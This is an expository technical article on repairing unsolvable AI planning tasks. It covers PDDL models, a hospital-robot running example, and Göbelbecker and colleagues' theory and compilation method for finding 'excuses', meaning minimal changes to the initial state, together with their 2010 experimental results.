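# Repairing Unsolvable Planning Tasks: Changes to the Initial State and the Domain Model

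## What is a planning task, and what can be changed when it has no solution?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing in advance a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. The program that chooses the actions, called a planner, has no built-in knowledge of the setting, such as a hospital or a warehouse. It receives a formal description of the current situation, the goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal according to that description.

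Sometimes the search finds no plan. The goal may be impossible in the actual situation, or the description may be wrong, for example because a person forgot to list a door or a camera missed an object on a table. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) was the first systematic treatment of this problem. Researchers have since built methods that look for a small change to the description that would make a plan possible. Some methods change the starting situation and others change the actions. With all of them, an obstacle that someone put into the description on purpose can look exactly like a mistake.

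### Facts, states and actions

Most of this work uses classical planning, the simplest form of the problem. It describes the world with facts, which are statements such as "the robot is in the lobby" that are either true or false at a given moment. A state is the set of facts that are true at that moment. Any fact missing from the set counts as false rather than unknown, a convention called the closed-world assumption.

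Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025), in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, give the standard definitions. A domain model is a pair (F, A), where F is the set of all facts that could ever hold and A is the set of actions. Each action consists of four sets of facts:

- pre⁺, the facts that must be true before the action
- pre⁻, the facts that must be false before it
- eff⁺, the facts it makes true
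- eff⁻, the facts it makes false

The first two sets are the action's preconditions and the last two its effects. An action is applicable in a state s if s contains all of pre⁺ and none of pre⁻. Applying it gives the successor state

s′ = (s \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺

In words, strike out what the action makes false, then add what it makes true. Everything else stays as it was.

A planning task consists of a domain model, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that can be applied in order from the initial state and that leads to a state containing every goal fact. If no plan exists, the task is unsolvable.

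The definitions rest on strong assumptions about the world. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) lists them: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, only the agent changes the world, and every action has exactly the effects the model predicts. Repair becomes interesting when the first or last assumption turns out to be false.

Modellers write realistic models using predicates with variables, such as at(x) for "the robot is in room x", and action schemas, such as move(x, y) for moving from any room to any other, rather than listing every fact. A model in this form is called lifted. Substituting the actual objects for the variables in every possible way produces the grounded model, which has a separate fact or action for each combination. Lifted models are usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues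 designed it for a planning competition so that different planners could run on the same problems (*PDDL*, 1998). A PDDL description consists of a domain, which contains the predicates and action schemas that many tasks share, and a problem, which contains the objects, initial state and goal of a single task.

### A robot that cannot reach the ward

A small hospital task will serve as the running example. A robot stands in the lobby and must get to the ward. It has two action schemas:

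```
(:action move
  :parameters (?x ?y - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?x) (connected ?x ?y)
                     (not (closed ?y)))
  :effect (and (at ?y) (not (at ?x))))

(:action inspect
  :parameters (?x ?y - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?x) (connected ?x ?y))
  :effect (inspected ?y))
```

Moving from x to y requires that the robot be in x, that the map connect x to y, and that y not be closed. Inspecting y from x has no such condition about closure, and it only records that the inspection took place. The task itself reads:

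```
(:objects lobby corridor lift ward - room)
(:init (at lobby)
       (connected lobby corridor)
       (connected corridor ward)
       (connected lift ward)
       (closed corridor))
(:goal (at ward))
```

The building has two possible routes to the ward, one through the corridor and one through the lift, but the map has no entry connecting the lobby to the lift. By the closed-world assumption, the planner treats that connection as false, whether the hospital has no such door or somebody forgot to enter it. The same assumption also helps the robot, because the list does not mention closed(lift) and the planner therefore treats the lift as open.

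An exhaustive search from the initial state shows that no plan exists. The robot is in the lobby, so only actions that start there can apply. The lobby's only outgoing connection is to the corridor, which leaves two candidate actions.

1. move(lobby, corridor) fails, because closed(corridor) is true and the action requires it to be false.
2. inspect(lobby, corridor) is applicable. It leads to a second state, identical to the first except that inspected(corridor) is now true.
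3. In this second state the robot is still in the lobby and the corridor is still closed, so the same move fails again. Repeating the inspection changes nothing.

The search has now found every reachable state. There are two, and neither contains at(ward). With four rooms, the model has 28 ground facts (four each for at, closed and inspected, and sixteen for connected), so there are 2²⁸ conceivable states, or about 268 million. The robot is in the ward in some of these, but no sequence of actions leads to any of them from the lobby.

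In the example, neither move nor inspect changes any connected or closed fact, so those listed in the initial state stay true for the whole plan, and those it omits stay false. Facts that no action can change are called static. The 1998 PDDL manual has a related notion, "timeless" facts, which hold in every task of a domain. Static facts, by contrast, can differ between tasks. The corridor may be closed in today's task and open in tomorrow's, but the robot cannot change this in either.

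### Which parts can be edited

*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) sorts the methods in the literature by the part of the task they change, and its categories fit the hospital example well.

The most obvious thing to change is the initial state. Adding connected(lobby, lift) gives the robot a two-step plan through the lift, and deleting closed(corridor) gives it one through the corridor. Some changes are useless, such as declaring that the robot is already in the ward. Others produce impossible states. Adding at(lift) without deleting at(lobby) puts the robot in two rooms at once, and nothing in the model rules this out. Göbelbecker and colleagues avoid this by storing the robot's position as a variable with one value, so a new position replaces the old one.

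A change to the set of objects could add a room missing from the map, such as a footbridge, and connections from the lobby to the footbridge and from there to the ward. This makes sense when a robot has seen only part of its surroundings. Göbelbecker and colleagues had encountered this problem with a household robot whose vision system failed to detect objects it needed to carry out its orders. They leave out the removal of objects because changing an object's properties can almost always have the same effect.

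The actions can also be changed. Removing the condition "y is not closed" from move makes the task solvable, and so does removing the condition that the rooms be connected, because the robot can then go straight from lobby to ward. Another option is to give inspect a new effect that makes closed(y) false, so that inspecting the corridor opens it, or to add a new action for opening rooms. Göbelbecker and colleagues acknowledged that changing the actions may be the better answer, for instance when the model lacks an action for unlocking a door. They set the option aside because there are many more ways to change actions than to change an initial state.

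In the hospital task, the initial state allows 28 single changes, one for each fact that could flip. The domain model allows many more. Grounding its two schemas over four rooms yields 32 actions, each with four sets of facts, and any of the 28 facts could be added to or removed from each set, which makes 3,584 single edits. Editing the lifted model instead leaves far fewer options. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) describe an atomic repair as a choice of an action schema, a predicate, one of the four sets, and whether to add or remove. The predicate may use only variables that the schema already has. For move(x, y) that allows ten possibilities, from at(x) to connected(y, x), and therefore forty single edits; inspect has forty more. Lifted edits are less precise, however, because one edit to the schema move alters all sixteen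 ground moves in every task that shares the domain model.

The last thing that can be changed is the goal. Dropping at(ward) leaves the hospital task with no goal facts, so every state satisfies the goal and the robot needs to do nothing, but this doesn't explain why it could not reach the ward. Göbelbecker and colleagues therefore do not accept ignoring a goal as an explanation of failure. They also point out that choosing which goals to give up is a research problem in its own right, called oversubscription planning. Pozanco and colleagues are more open to changing the goal in their survey. A driver who meets a roadblock may be content to park a little further away, and it may be sensible for a truck low on fuel to deliver only one of two packages. In those cases, though, the person who set the goal would accept a substitute. Researchers working on repair generally assume that the goal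 is fixed and look for what would have to be different for the planner to reach it.

### Model repair, model learning and plan repair

Model learning is one of two related problems that are easy to confuse with model repair. It aims to produce a model from data. In *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025), for example, the learner receives random sequences of states and actions generated by a hidden domain and has to infer the domain's action schemas. Model repair starts with an existing model and requirements it fails to meet, such as "this task must have a plan".

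The line between learning a domain model and repairing one is partly a convention. Bercher and colleagues draw it by how finished the starting model is. Learning starts from a fragment, or from a model that a planner can read but that does not yet capture how the domain works. Repair can start from a model that already solves some tasks or is even in production use. The hospital model already solves some tasks, since a robot that starts in the lift instead of the lobby can reach the ward in one move. In principle, though, learning is a special case of repair, because even an empty model is a model. Bercher and colleagues also reserve "model repair" for changes to the domain model, and include the 2010 work on initial states as a borderline case because of its importance. In the wider sense, a repair is any set of edits to the task or the domain model that makes it meet a stated requirement.

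Plan repair starts from an existing plan that has gone wrong. Suppose the corridor had been open, the robot had set out, and someone had closed the ward while the robot was halfway there. The state the robot observes now differs from the one the model predicted. Göbelbecker and colleagues considered this less of a problem than an unsolvable task, since an agent can usually notice the discrepancy and plan again from where it is. If planning again also fails, the robot is back with an unsolvable task. Some plan repair methods also change the model. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), which deals with planners that break large tasks into smaller ones, describes a technique that rewrites the domain so that the last action produces the state the agent actually observed. This edit is meant to rescue one plan, not to describe how the action works in general.

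### Four places to write a safety rule

A safety rule requires that certain states or actions never occur, whatever the goal. For example, the robot must not enter a closed room. The classical definition of a planning task has no separate component for safety rules, so the modeller has to express them elsewhere, usually in one of four places.

It can be a precondition, such as "y is not closed" in the hospital model's move action, which makes the forbidden action inapplicable. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) also uses preconditions to correct an office workflow in which a planner found a way for an application to be both approved and escalated for concerns about the client. One of its suggested fixes is to add "the client is safe" as a precondition of direct approval. In that paper the goal describes something that should never happen, so the repair has to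 make the task unsolvable, whereas repairs usually make a task solvable.

The rule can also depend on a fact that a precondition checks. The condition in move does not refer to any particular room, so it applies to the corridor only because the initial state contains closed(corridor). A missing fact can have the same effect. For example, leaving connected(lobby, lift) out of the initial state would be enough to keep the hospital's robots out of the lift.

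A third option is a constraint on every state the plan passes through. PDDL3, the version of the language that Gerevini and Long (2005) proposed in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, has an operator "always" for this. A plan satisfies "always φ" if φ holds in the initial state and in every state after it. For the hospital one could write:

```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?x - room)
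            (not (and (at ?x) (closed ?x))))))
```

Gerevini and Long allowed such constraints in the domain file because some of them express safety conditions or operating procedures rather than physical limits. More recent work on robots does the same. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a constraint that no block may ever rest on a fragile one.

The constraint and the precondition are similar but not interchangeable. Suppose move had no condition about closed rooms and only the constraint ruled them out. The robot could then reach the ward through the corridor, but the plan would be invalid because the robot is in a closed room in the middle state. *SLoSa* (2026), another study of robot planning, classes such a plan as a safety violation and reserves the term "goal failure" for plans that are safe but do not reach the goal. If the robot starts in a closed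 room, the precondition lets it leave, but no plan can satisfy the constraint because the initial state already violates it. Weld and Etzioni had anticipated this difficulty with a rule they called "dont-disturb", which forbids the agent to create new violations but does not hold it responsible for existing ones. It takes priority over the goal, so an agent that can obey an order only by breaking the rule should refuse.

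The fourth place to make a change is the goal. An ordinary goal concerns only the final state, so adding "the robot is not in a closed room" to the hospital goal would not keep the robot out of the corridor, since it ends up in the ward, which is open. The 1998 version of PDDL had safety constraints that worked in roughly this way. A plan could break one along the way if it was true again at the end. According to *PDDL papers*, a history of the language kept by the main planning conference (ICAPS), the 2000 competition left out these constraints along with other features that no competition had used.

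For the goal to depend on what happened earlier, the model must record it. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) do this with a danger counter in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. Certain actions raise the counter in dangerous circumstances, such as putting a knife on a table with a child nearby, and the goal requires the counter to be zero when the plan ends. In the hospital, moving into a closed room would add one to the counter, and the goal would become "the robot is in the ward and the counter is zero". The robot could still take the corridor, but it would arrive with a count of one, so the plan would fail.

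## What makes a change to the initial state a good excuse?

The idea of an excuse came from the household robot whose vision system missed objects. Göbelbecker and colleagues at the University of Freiburg built on their experience with DESIRE, the German Service Robotics Initiative. It was easy to detect that the planner had found no plan, but the group wanted the robot to tell its user what had gone wrong. Nobody could list in advance everything that might go wrong in a home, so they looked for a method that would work for any planning task.

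One answer to "why is there no plan?" is a proof that none exists, such as the exhaustive search of the hospital task. Some planners can produce such proofs, but *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) calls them "not very satisfying as explanations". They give the user nothing to act on. Göbelbecker and colleagues instead proposed a counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if something were different, such as "if the kitchen door were unlocked, the robot could tidy the kitchen table". A person debugging the model can use this to see where to look for the mistake. A robot at work can ask someone to unlock the door, or look for a way to unlock it itself.

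Diehl, Chakraborti and Ramirez-Amaro (2023), in *Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks for Guided Learning*, used excuses to decide what a person should teach a robot. Their robot had to store a plate in a drawer, but it had no action for opening one. A search for the smallest helpful change to the initial state returned the excuse "the drawer is open", and the person then demonstrated only how to open the drawer, in virtual reality. Five people tried this in two kitchen scenarios. Demonstrating only the missing step took on average 61% less time than demonstrating the whole task, and the robot could then find a plan in every case. The participants were all PhD students and the researchers had chosen the gaps in the robot's knowledge, so the saving could be quite different for other people and tasks.

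Diehl and colleagues also describe how such guidance can fail. In the second kitchen, a chair blocks the drawer. Someone asked to clear the drawer might push the chair to a spot where it blocks the plate, so there would still be no plan. An excuse guarantees a plan only from the state in which the listed changes have been made and everything else has stayed the same.

### The formal definition

Göbelbecker and colleagues describe a state with fluents, which are variables that have one value at a time, such as robot_pos = room0. An ordinary fact is a fluent whose value is true or false. They write C for a task's set of objects, s₀ for its initial state and s\* for its goal. An excuse for an unsolvable task is a pair χ = (C_χ, s_χ), a new set of objects and a new initial state, that meets three conditions:

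1. C ⊆ C_χ, so an excuse may add objects but not delete them.
2. If a fluent has different values in s₀ and s_χ, it does not contribute to the goal.
3. With C_χ and s_χ in place of C and s₀, and the same domain and goal, the task has a plan.

A fluent f contributes to the goal if there is some state, not necessarily the initial one, in which the goal is false and setting f to some value x makes it true. If the goal is "the book is on the shelf and the lamp is off", both the book's position and the lamp contribute, because either could be the only unmet condition. An excuse may not give a contributing fluent any new value. For example, if the robot must end up in a certain room, no excuse may change where it starts.

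The choice between multi-valued fluents and true-or-false facts matters a good deal when a program searches for the smallest change to the initial state. Göbelbecker and colleagues use multi-valued fluents, which keep an object from being in two places at once, though they call this a matter of convenience. Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, use true-or-false facts. In their example, a driver is stuck at a coffee shop and cannot walk to the depot where the truck is. Moving the driver to the depot takes two edits, one to make the old location false and one to make the new location true. Making only the second edit puts the driver in both places and also makes the deliveries possible, so a search for the fewest edits would choose this impossible state.

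Gigante and colleagues have the modeller rule out such states with extra formulas called plausibility constraints. Multi-valued fluents make these formulas unnecessary for positions, but other nonsensical states remain possible. For example, a connection between two rooms is still a separate fact for each direction, so an excuse can add a door that works only one way.

### Two locked doors and two keys

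Göbelbecker and colleagues explain their definitions with a small task from a domain they call Keys. A robot in room0 has to reach room1. It can walk through unlocked doors, carry keys, and unlock a door when it has the right key.

| Door | Leads from room0 to | Opened by | Where that key is |
|---|---|---|---|
| door1 (locked) | room1, the goal | key1 | room2 |
| door2 (locked) | room2 | key2 | room1 |

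Each key lies behind the door that the other key opens, so the robot cannot leave room0. Many changes would be excuses. Door1 could be unlocked. If door2 were unlocked instead, the robot could fetch key1 from room2, come back and open door1. Either key could be in room0, or the robot could already have it. A third key that fits door1 could also be in room0. Starting the robot in room1 is not an excuse, since its position contributes to the goal.

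An excuse is *acceptable* if it contains no needless changes. Formally, χ is at least as acceptable as χ′ if

C_χ ⊆ C_χ′ and (s₀ △ s_χ) ⊆ (s₀ △ s_χ′)

where △ stands for the assignments on which two states differ. The acceptable excuses are the minimal ones in this ordering. Moving both keys into room0 is not acceptable, because moving either one would do.

Excuses are compared by whether one set of changes contains the other, not by how many changes each makes. The third key requires a new object and two facts about it, whereas unlocking door1 changes a single fact, yet both excuses are acceptable because neither set contains the other. In a later talk on the same work, *Try to find a good excuse!*, Nebel and Göbelbecker (2015) list other possible orderings, including by the number of changes and by their total weight. Diehl and colleagues use the number of changes, but even then six single-change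 excuses in the Keys task would tie.

### Tracing an excuse back to its cause

"Door1 is unlocked" is a rather shallow excuse, since the robot could unlock door1 itself if it had key1. Göbelbecker and colleagues make this precise with regression, which means working backwards from what a plan needs. They take an excuse χ and a plan Ψ that works from its state s_χ, and write nec(s_χ, Ψ, s\*) for the conditions on s_χ that Ψ needs in order to run and reach the goal. Then they return to the original initial state and make those conditions the new goal. Any acceptable excuse χ′ that also works as an acceptable excuse for this new task is at least as good as χ. (The printed definition has χ′ inside nec, apparently a slip, because Ψ starts from the state of χ.)

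For "door1 is unlocked", the steps are as follows.

1. The plan is a single move from room0 to room1.
2. It needs the robot to be in room0, door1 to connect the two rooms, and door1 to be unlocked.
3. In the original state only the last of these is false, so the new goal amounts to getting door1 unlocked and having the robot in room0.
4. The robot cannot achieve this either. The new task therefore needs an excuse too, and that excuse may not change the lock on door1, which now contributes to the goal.
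5. Putting key1 in room0 works, because the robot can pick it up and unlock the door.

"Key1 is within reach" is therefore at least as good an excuse as "door1 is unlocked". The rule about the goal that kept the robot from starting in room1 now also keeps the door from starting unlocked, so the change moves one step further back.

One excuse is *better* than another if it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. Göbelbecker and colleagues expect that regression will usually end at static facts, since no action can make them true. In the hospital task it ends immediately, because the robot cannot open a corridor or create a connection. Static facts can be worth watching even when a plan exists. Pozanco and colleagues describe work from 2021 that computes which of them would allow a better plan if they changed, then monitors those facts while the plan runs.

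Nebel and Göbelbecker's talk gives an example of a chain of three excuses. A robot has to fetch a book from behind door 2, which is locked. It could do so if door 2 were unlocked, if it had key 2, or if door 1 were unlocked, since key 2 is behind door 1. Door 1 has no key, so the chain stops there unless the excuse may add one.

The talk also uses a simpler test for which excuse is deeper. An excuse E is preferred to E′ if some plan from the initial state as changed by E to the goal passes through a state that satisfies E′. This relation is not transitive, because actions can undo things. For example, a robot may use up fuel bringing about E′ and then lack the fuel to reach a third excuse, E″, which it could have reached if E′ had been true from the start. Nebel and Göbelbecker suggest taking the transitive closure, so that an excuse is also preferred to everything further along the chain.

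### When two excuses explain each other

In the Keys task the chain never ends. The robot could unlock door2 if it had key2. It could get key2 from room1 if door1 were unlocked, and it could unlock door1 if it had key1, but key1 is behind door2. Göbelbecker and colleagues compare this to the children's song *There's a Hole in the Bucket*, in which mending a bucket requires a bucket. The excuses "door2 is unlocked" and "the robot has key2" are each at least as good as the other.

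They therefore define a *good* excuse as one where either no other excuse is better, or it and some different excuse are each at least as good as the other. Adding objects could break the circle, since a new key for door1 would not depend on any other door. They judged the cyclic excuses at least as intuitive. This seems right, since "if I had key2" is a more natural thing to tell someone than "if there were a third key".

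They introduce "door1 is unlocked" as an unsatisfactory excuse, but under the definition it is a good one because it belongs to the cycle too. With door1 unlocked, the robot could walk into room1, take key2, return and unlock door2. This plan is odd because the robot reaches its goal partway through, but the definition allows it. The 2015 talk lists an unlocked door 1 among the members of such a cycle and treats them all as equally plausible.

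To choose among good excuses, Göbelbecker and colleagues assign each change a cost and call a good excuse with the lowest total cost *perfect*. In their experiments, changing an existing value cost 1 and giving a value to a fluent that had none cost 0.5. The costs can only be estimates, because the planner has no action that would turn the actual initial state into the excuse state. Several excuses can be perfect at once. For example, if every changed value costs 1, "door2 is unlocked" and "the robot has key2" tie for the lowest total.

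A perfect excuse is a good excuse with the lowest cost, but some acceptable excuses may have a lower cost still. Suppose that in the book example unlocking door 1 has a cost of five and giving the robot key 2 has a cost of one. Only the unlocked door is a good excuse, because it would explain how the robot came to have the key. The unlocked door may be the right diagnosis, but a person who just wants the book would do better to hand over the key.

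Cycles also separate excuses from older ideas in logic that Göbelbecker and colleagues discuss. Abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Peirce, looks for hypotheses that together with a background theory imply an observation. Consistency-based diagnosis assumes that everything works normally, then drops as few of those assumptions as it must to fit the measurements. Belief revision changes a set of beliefs to accommodate a new one. All three have parallels to acceptable, good and perfect excuses, as long as the excuses are not cyclic. But they work with a theory, while a planning task has actions that turn one state into another. A diagnosis can assume that a door is unlocked. In planning, a robot might have been able to unlock the door, so it makes sense to ask what stopped it, and the answer can lead back to the same door.

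### What the goal restriction excludes and what it lets through

The ban on changing fluents that contribute to the goal rules out the trivial excuse, but it also rules out some useful ones. In the hospital task, "if I were in the lift" is a useful excuse, because a porter could carry the robot there and the ward is one move from the lift. The ban excludes this excuse because the goal concerns the robot's position.

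Whether this happens depends on how the modeller writes the task. The 2015 talk uses true-or-false facts and bans only the facts that the goal mentions, which rules out at(ward) but allows at(lift). Nebel and Göbelbecker mention the stricter option of banning every fact that excludes a goal fact. For positions, this has the same result as the 2010 rule.

The drawer task in the teaching study is a harder case for the 2010 definition. The goal is to have a plate stored in a drawer and the drawer closed. Diehl and colleagues require only that the new state not already satisfy the whole goal, so they count both "the plate is in the drawer" and "the drawer is open" as minimal excuses. They prefer the open drawer because it leads to a shorter demonstration. The 2010 definition allows neither, because an excuse may not change any fact that contributes to the goal, even in the opposite direction.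 It therefore excludes the most helpful excuse along with the useless one. The looser rule admits both, so someone still has to choose between them.

Gigante and colleagues have no general rule against changing goal facts in the initial state. In the hospital example, their basic definition would accept placing the robot in the ward from the start, unless the modeller wrote a plausibility constraint against it. This is more flexible, but the modeller must think of the bad answers beforehand, which the Freiburg group had hoped to avoid.

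The 2010 rule also accepts some strange excuses. Three single changes solve the hospital task without changing the robot's position: opening the corridor, connecting the lobby to the lift, and connecting the lobby directly to the ward. The last may mean putting a door through a solid wall. All three concern static facts, so all are good, and if they cost the same, all are perfect. Different costs could distinguish them, but someone has to set those costs. None of the definitions depends on whether somebody closed the corridor on purpose.

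Some unsolvable tasks have no excuse. If the hospital robot's goal is for the corridor to be open, no action can achieve it, because none opens rooms, and no excuse may change closed(corridor), because that fact contributes to the goal. Adding an action for opening rooms would make the task solvable. Nebel and Göbelbecker point out that whenever a change to the initial state helps, some change to the actions would also help, but the reverse is not true. They still considered only changes to the initial state, and ended their talk by asking whether anyone could find a reasonable definition of an excuse that changes the actions.

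## How does a planner find an excuse?

Göbelbecker and colleagues use a method that first determines from the domain model which changes could appear in a good excuse. It then adds actions that make those changes, so that an existing planner can look for the excuse and the plan together. The definition of a good excuse also suggests a simple procedure, which is to find any acceptable excuse, look for another that explains it, and continue until nothing better turns up. They rejected this procedure because the chain of explanations could be long.

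### Narrowing down the changes

The method starts by building two kinds of graph from the action schemas. The causal graph shows which fluents depend on which others. It has an arrow from u to v if some action needs u as a precondition and changes v, or changes both u and v. In the Keys domain, moving needs an unlocked door, so an arrow runs from the locks to the robot's position. Picking up a key depends on where the robot is, so another arrow runs from the robot's position to the keys. Unlocking a door depends on where the key is, so a third runs from the keys back to the locks. These arrows form the same cycle in which the Keys excuses explain each other.

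A domain transition graph shows how a single fluent can change. Its nodes are the fluent's values, and an arrow leads from one value to another if an action can change the first into the second. The arrow's label lists the action's other preconditions. For a lock, an arrow leads from "locked" to "unlocked", and its label includes having the right key.

The method works backwards from the goal to collect the relevant values of each fluent. It starts with the values the goal may require, then adds those that may be necessary to reach them, and repeats this until no new values appear. In the hospital task, "open" is the only relevant value for a room's closure, because no action requires a room to be closed.

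Göbelbecker and colleagues call a change static if the domain transition graph has no path from the old value to the new one, even ignoring the labels. This includes every change to a static fact and some changes to facts that actions can alter. For example, most models have actions for moving an object but none for giving a position to an object that lacks one. Supplying the missing position is then a static change, which is appropriate when a robot's camera has failed to locate the object.

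They proved that if the causal graph has no cycles, every good excuse consists only of static changes, provided that two conditions hold:

- Every static fluent is *mutex-free*. Changing it to make one transition possible never prevents another.
- Every non-static fluent is *strongly connected*. From any of its relevant values, a path leads to all the others.

A second theorem allows cycles in the causal graph, as long as each cycle contains at least one mutex-free fluent. Good excuses can then also include changes to fluents on a cycle.

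The proof of the first theorem starts with an excuse that includes a change the robot's actions could in principle make. A path in the domain transition graph leads to the new value, and the labels along it list the actions' preconditions. Any preconditions that are static facts can be changed in the initial state without breaking anything else, because they are mutex-free. The same reasoning applies to any that are not static. Without cycles this process must end, and it leaves an excuse made only of static changes that explains the original one. Strong connectedness matters because achieving one condition may disturb another, which the robot must then be able to restore. The proof of the second theorem removes all effects that change the mutex-free fluent on each cycle, which makes the fluent static and breaks the cycle.

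A fluent is easy to recognise as mutex-free in two cases. In the first, all actions that depend on it need the same value. In the second, the precondition refers to an object that the action otherwise leaves unspecified, such as the key in "unlock this door with some key". A new key can always satisfy this precondition without changing the existing keys.

The hospital task meets the conditions of the first theorem. Only 14 of its 28 possible single changes remain: opening the corridor, or adding one of the 13 connections that the map lacks.

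The method can miss an excuse when a domain does not meet the conditions. Suppose a robot can load a steriliser only when its door is open and run it only when the door is shut, but the modeller forgot to include actions for moving the door. The door is shut, the steriliser is empty, and the goal is to have sterile instruments. Opening the door in the initial state doesn't help, because the robot could then load the steriliser but not run it. Starting with the instruments already inside would be an excuse. However, the robot has an action for loading instruments, so this change is not static, and it is not on a cycle either. The method therefore leaves it off the list and finds no excuse. Göbelbecker and colleagues acknowledged that many domains as a whole do not meet their conditions, but judged that enough fluents usually do for the shorter list to save a lot of time with little loss of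 quality.

### Turning the search into a planning task

The next step is a compilation, which means rewriting one problem as an ordinary planning task so that an existing planner can solve it. For each change on the list, the compiled task has an action that makes it. The planner may use these change actions only before its first ordinary action. To enforce this, every ordinary action sets a fact called "started", and every change action requires that fact to be false. The hospital domain would become:

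```
(:action open-room
  :parameters (?y - room)
  :precondition (and (not (started)) (closed ?y)
                     (not (unused ?y)))
  :effect (and (not (closed ?y))
               (increase (total-cost) 10)))

(:action connect
  :parameters (?x ?y - room)
  :precondition (and (not (started))
                     (not (connected ?x ?y))
                     (not (unused ?x)) (not (unused ?y)))
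  :effect (and (connected ?x ?y)
               (increase (total-cost) 10)))

(:action add-room
  :parameters (?x - room)
  :precondition (and (not (started)) (unused ?x))
  :effect (and (not (unused ?x))
               (increase (total-cost) 10)))

(:action move
  :parameters (?x ?y - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?x) (connected ?x ?y)
                     (not (closed ?y)))
  :effect (and (at ?y) (not (at ?x)) (started)
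               (increase (total-cost) 1)))
```

The action inspect gets the same two extra effects as move. Any plan for this task begins with change actions that turn the original initial state into the excuse state, and the rest is an ordinary plan from there.

Most planners list all objects before they start searching, so they cannot add new ones during the search. The compiled task therefore contains a few spare objects of each type, marked as unused. The action add-room activates a spare room, and connect can then link it to others. Move needs no extra check, since the robot cannot be in an unused room and no connection leads to one. If an action's preconditions do not already rule out an unused object, the compilation adds a check that the object is in use. Göbelbecker and colleagues capped the number of spares per type at a small constant.

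The costs make the planner choose a smaller excuse even when it needs a longer plan. Suppose one excuse changes one fact and needs a plan of twelve moves, and another changes two facts and needs one move. If every change and every move cost 1, the totals would be 13 and 3, and the planner would choose the larger excuse. The compilation therefore multiplies the cost of each change by an upper bound on the length of the plan. With a factor of 20, the totals become 32 and 41, and the planner chooses the smaller excuse.

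A factor of 10 is enough for the hospital, where no plan needs more than a few moves:

| Changes | Plan afterwards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open the corridor | 2 moves | 12 |
| Connect the lobby to the lift | 2 moves | 12 |
| Connect the lobby to the ward | 1 move | 11 |
| Add a footbridge and connect it to the lobby and the ward | 2 moves | 32 |

The lowest-cost excuse is the dubious direct connection from the lobby to the ward. The first three excuses each make one change, so plan length breaks the tie, and the shortcut gives the shortest plan. Raising the cost of new connections would make opening the corridor the lowest-cost excuse. But the 2010 implementation assigns one cost to all changes to the same fluent, so it cannot give a new connection through a solid wall a higher cost than one through a door missing from the model.

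If the planner returns a solution with the lowest possible total cost, the excuse is acceptable, because leaving out any unnecessary changes would have given a lower-cost solution. If the excuse changes only static facts, it is also perfect, meaning that no good excuse costs less. However, the planner can compare only excuses that the change actions can produce with the available spare objects. A planner that does not minimize cost still returns a valid excuse, but the excuse may include unnecessary changes.

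### Following an excuse around a cycle

An excuse that changes a non-static fact may not be good, because another excuse may explain it. The method then applies regression, making the plan's requirements the new goal and searching for a further excuse, and repeats this as needed. If it finds no further excuse, it returns the last one. If it finds only excuses it has already seen, they form a cycle, and it returns the lowest-cost excuse in that cycle.

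This method does not always find the lowest-cost good excuse. In the book example, key 2 has a cost of one and unlocking door 1 has a cost of five, as before. Suppose the planner could also add a hatch through which the robot can reach the book, at a cost of two. The planner first picks the key because it has the lowest cost. Regression then leads to the unlocked door, so the method returns an excuse with a cost of five. The hatch would also have been a good excuse, but the second search never finds it because it doesn't help the robot get the key.

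### The 2010 experiments

Göbelbecker and colleagues built their method on the planner Fast Downward and tested it on tasks from planning competitions. In Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. In Rovers, vehicles explore a planet, and in Storage, hoists move crates. To make the tasks unsolvable, the researchers deleted random facts from the initial state or removed objects that every plan needed, such as all the aeroplanes. They did this four times, so each version was missing more facts or objects than the one before.

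They compared an optimal search, which guarantees the lowest total cost, with a faster search that does not. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory. The table gives some of their results for the undamaged tasks and for the fourth round of damage. A dash means the search found no solution within the limits.

| Task | Undamaged, fast | Undamaged, optimal | Round 4, fast | Round 4, optimal |
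|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistics-04 | 0.78 s | 1.43 s | 0.52 s (cost 2.5) | 1.29 s (cost 2.5) |
| logistics-08 | 1.27 s | 76.80 s | 0.96 s (cost 5.5) | 1,759.87 s (cost 4.5) |
| rovers-04 | 5.01 s | 6.53 s | 9.45 s (cost 12) | – |
| storage-01 | 1.77 s | 1.83 s | 1.82 s (cost 4.5) | 11.12 s (cost 3.5) |
| storage-10 | 88.07 s | 214.10 s | 257.10 s (cost 4) | – |
| storage-12 | 131.36 s | – | – | – |
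| storage-15 | 1,383.65 s | – | – | – |

The 17 tasks gave 68 damaged versions. The fast search found an excuse for 60 of them and the optimal search for 29. All eight failures of the fast search were in the two largest Storage tasks. In 21 of the 29 cases where both searches succeeded, the fast search's excuse had the lowest possible cost. The worst case was the second round of rovers-04, where the fast search returned an excuse with a cost of 5 instead of 2 and took three times as long as the optimal search.

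Removing more facts made little difference to the fast search but often slowed the optimal one considerably. Göbelbecker and colleagues suggest that the number of acceptable excuses grows sharply as more facts go missing. This makes it much harder to find the optimal excuse, but no harder to find an acceptable one.

Even the undamaged tasks could take a long time, because the compiled version still contained the change actions. A planner normally checks static facts once, before it starts searching, and discards the actions they rule out. In the original hospital task, this leaves two of the sixteen ground moves, from the corridor to the ward and from the lift to the ward. When the planner can add connections and open the corridor, it has to keep all sixteen. It also has to track 14 facts it could previously ignore, which allow 2¹⁴, or 16,384, starting states. The same happens to the connections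 between areas in Storage. Göbelbecker and colleagues give this as the main reason for the long running times, but they report no times without the change actions, so it is unclear how large the effect was.

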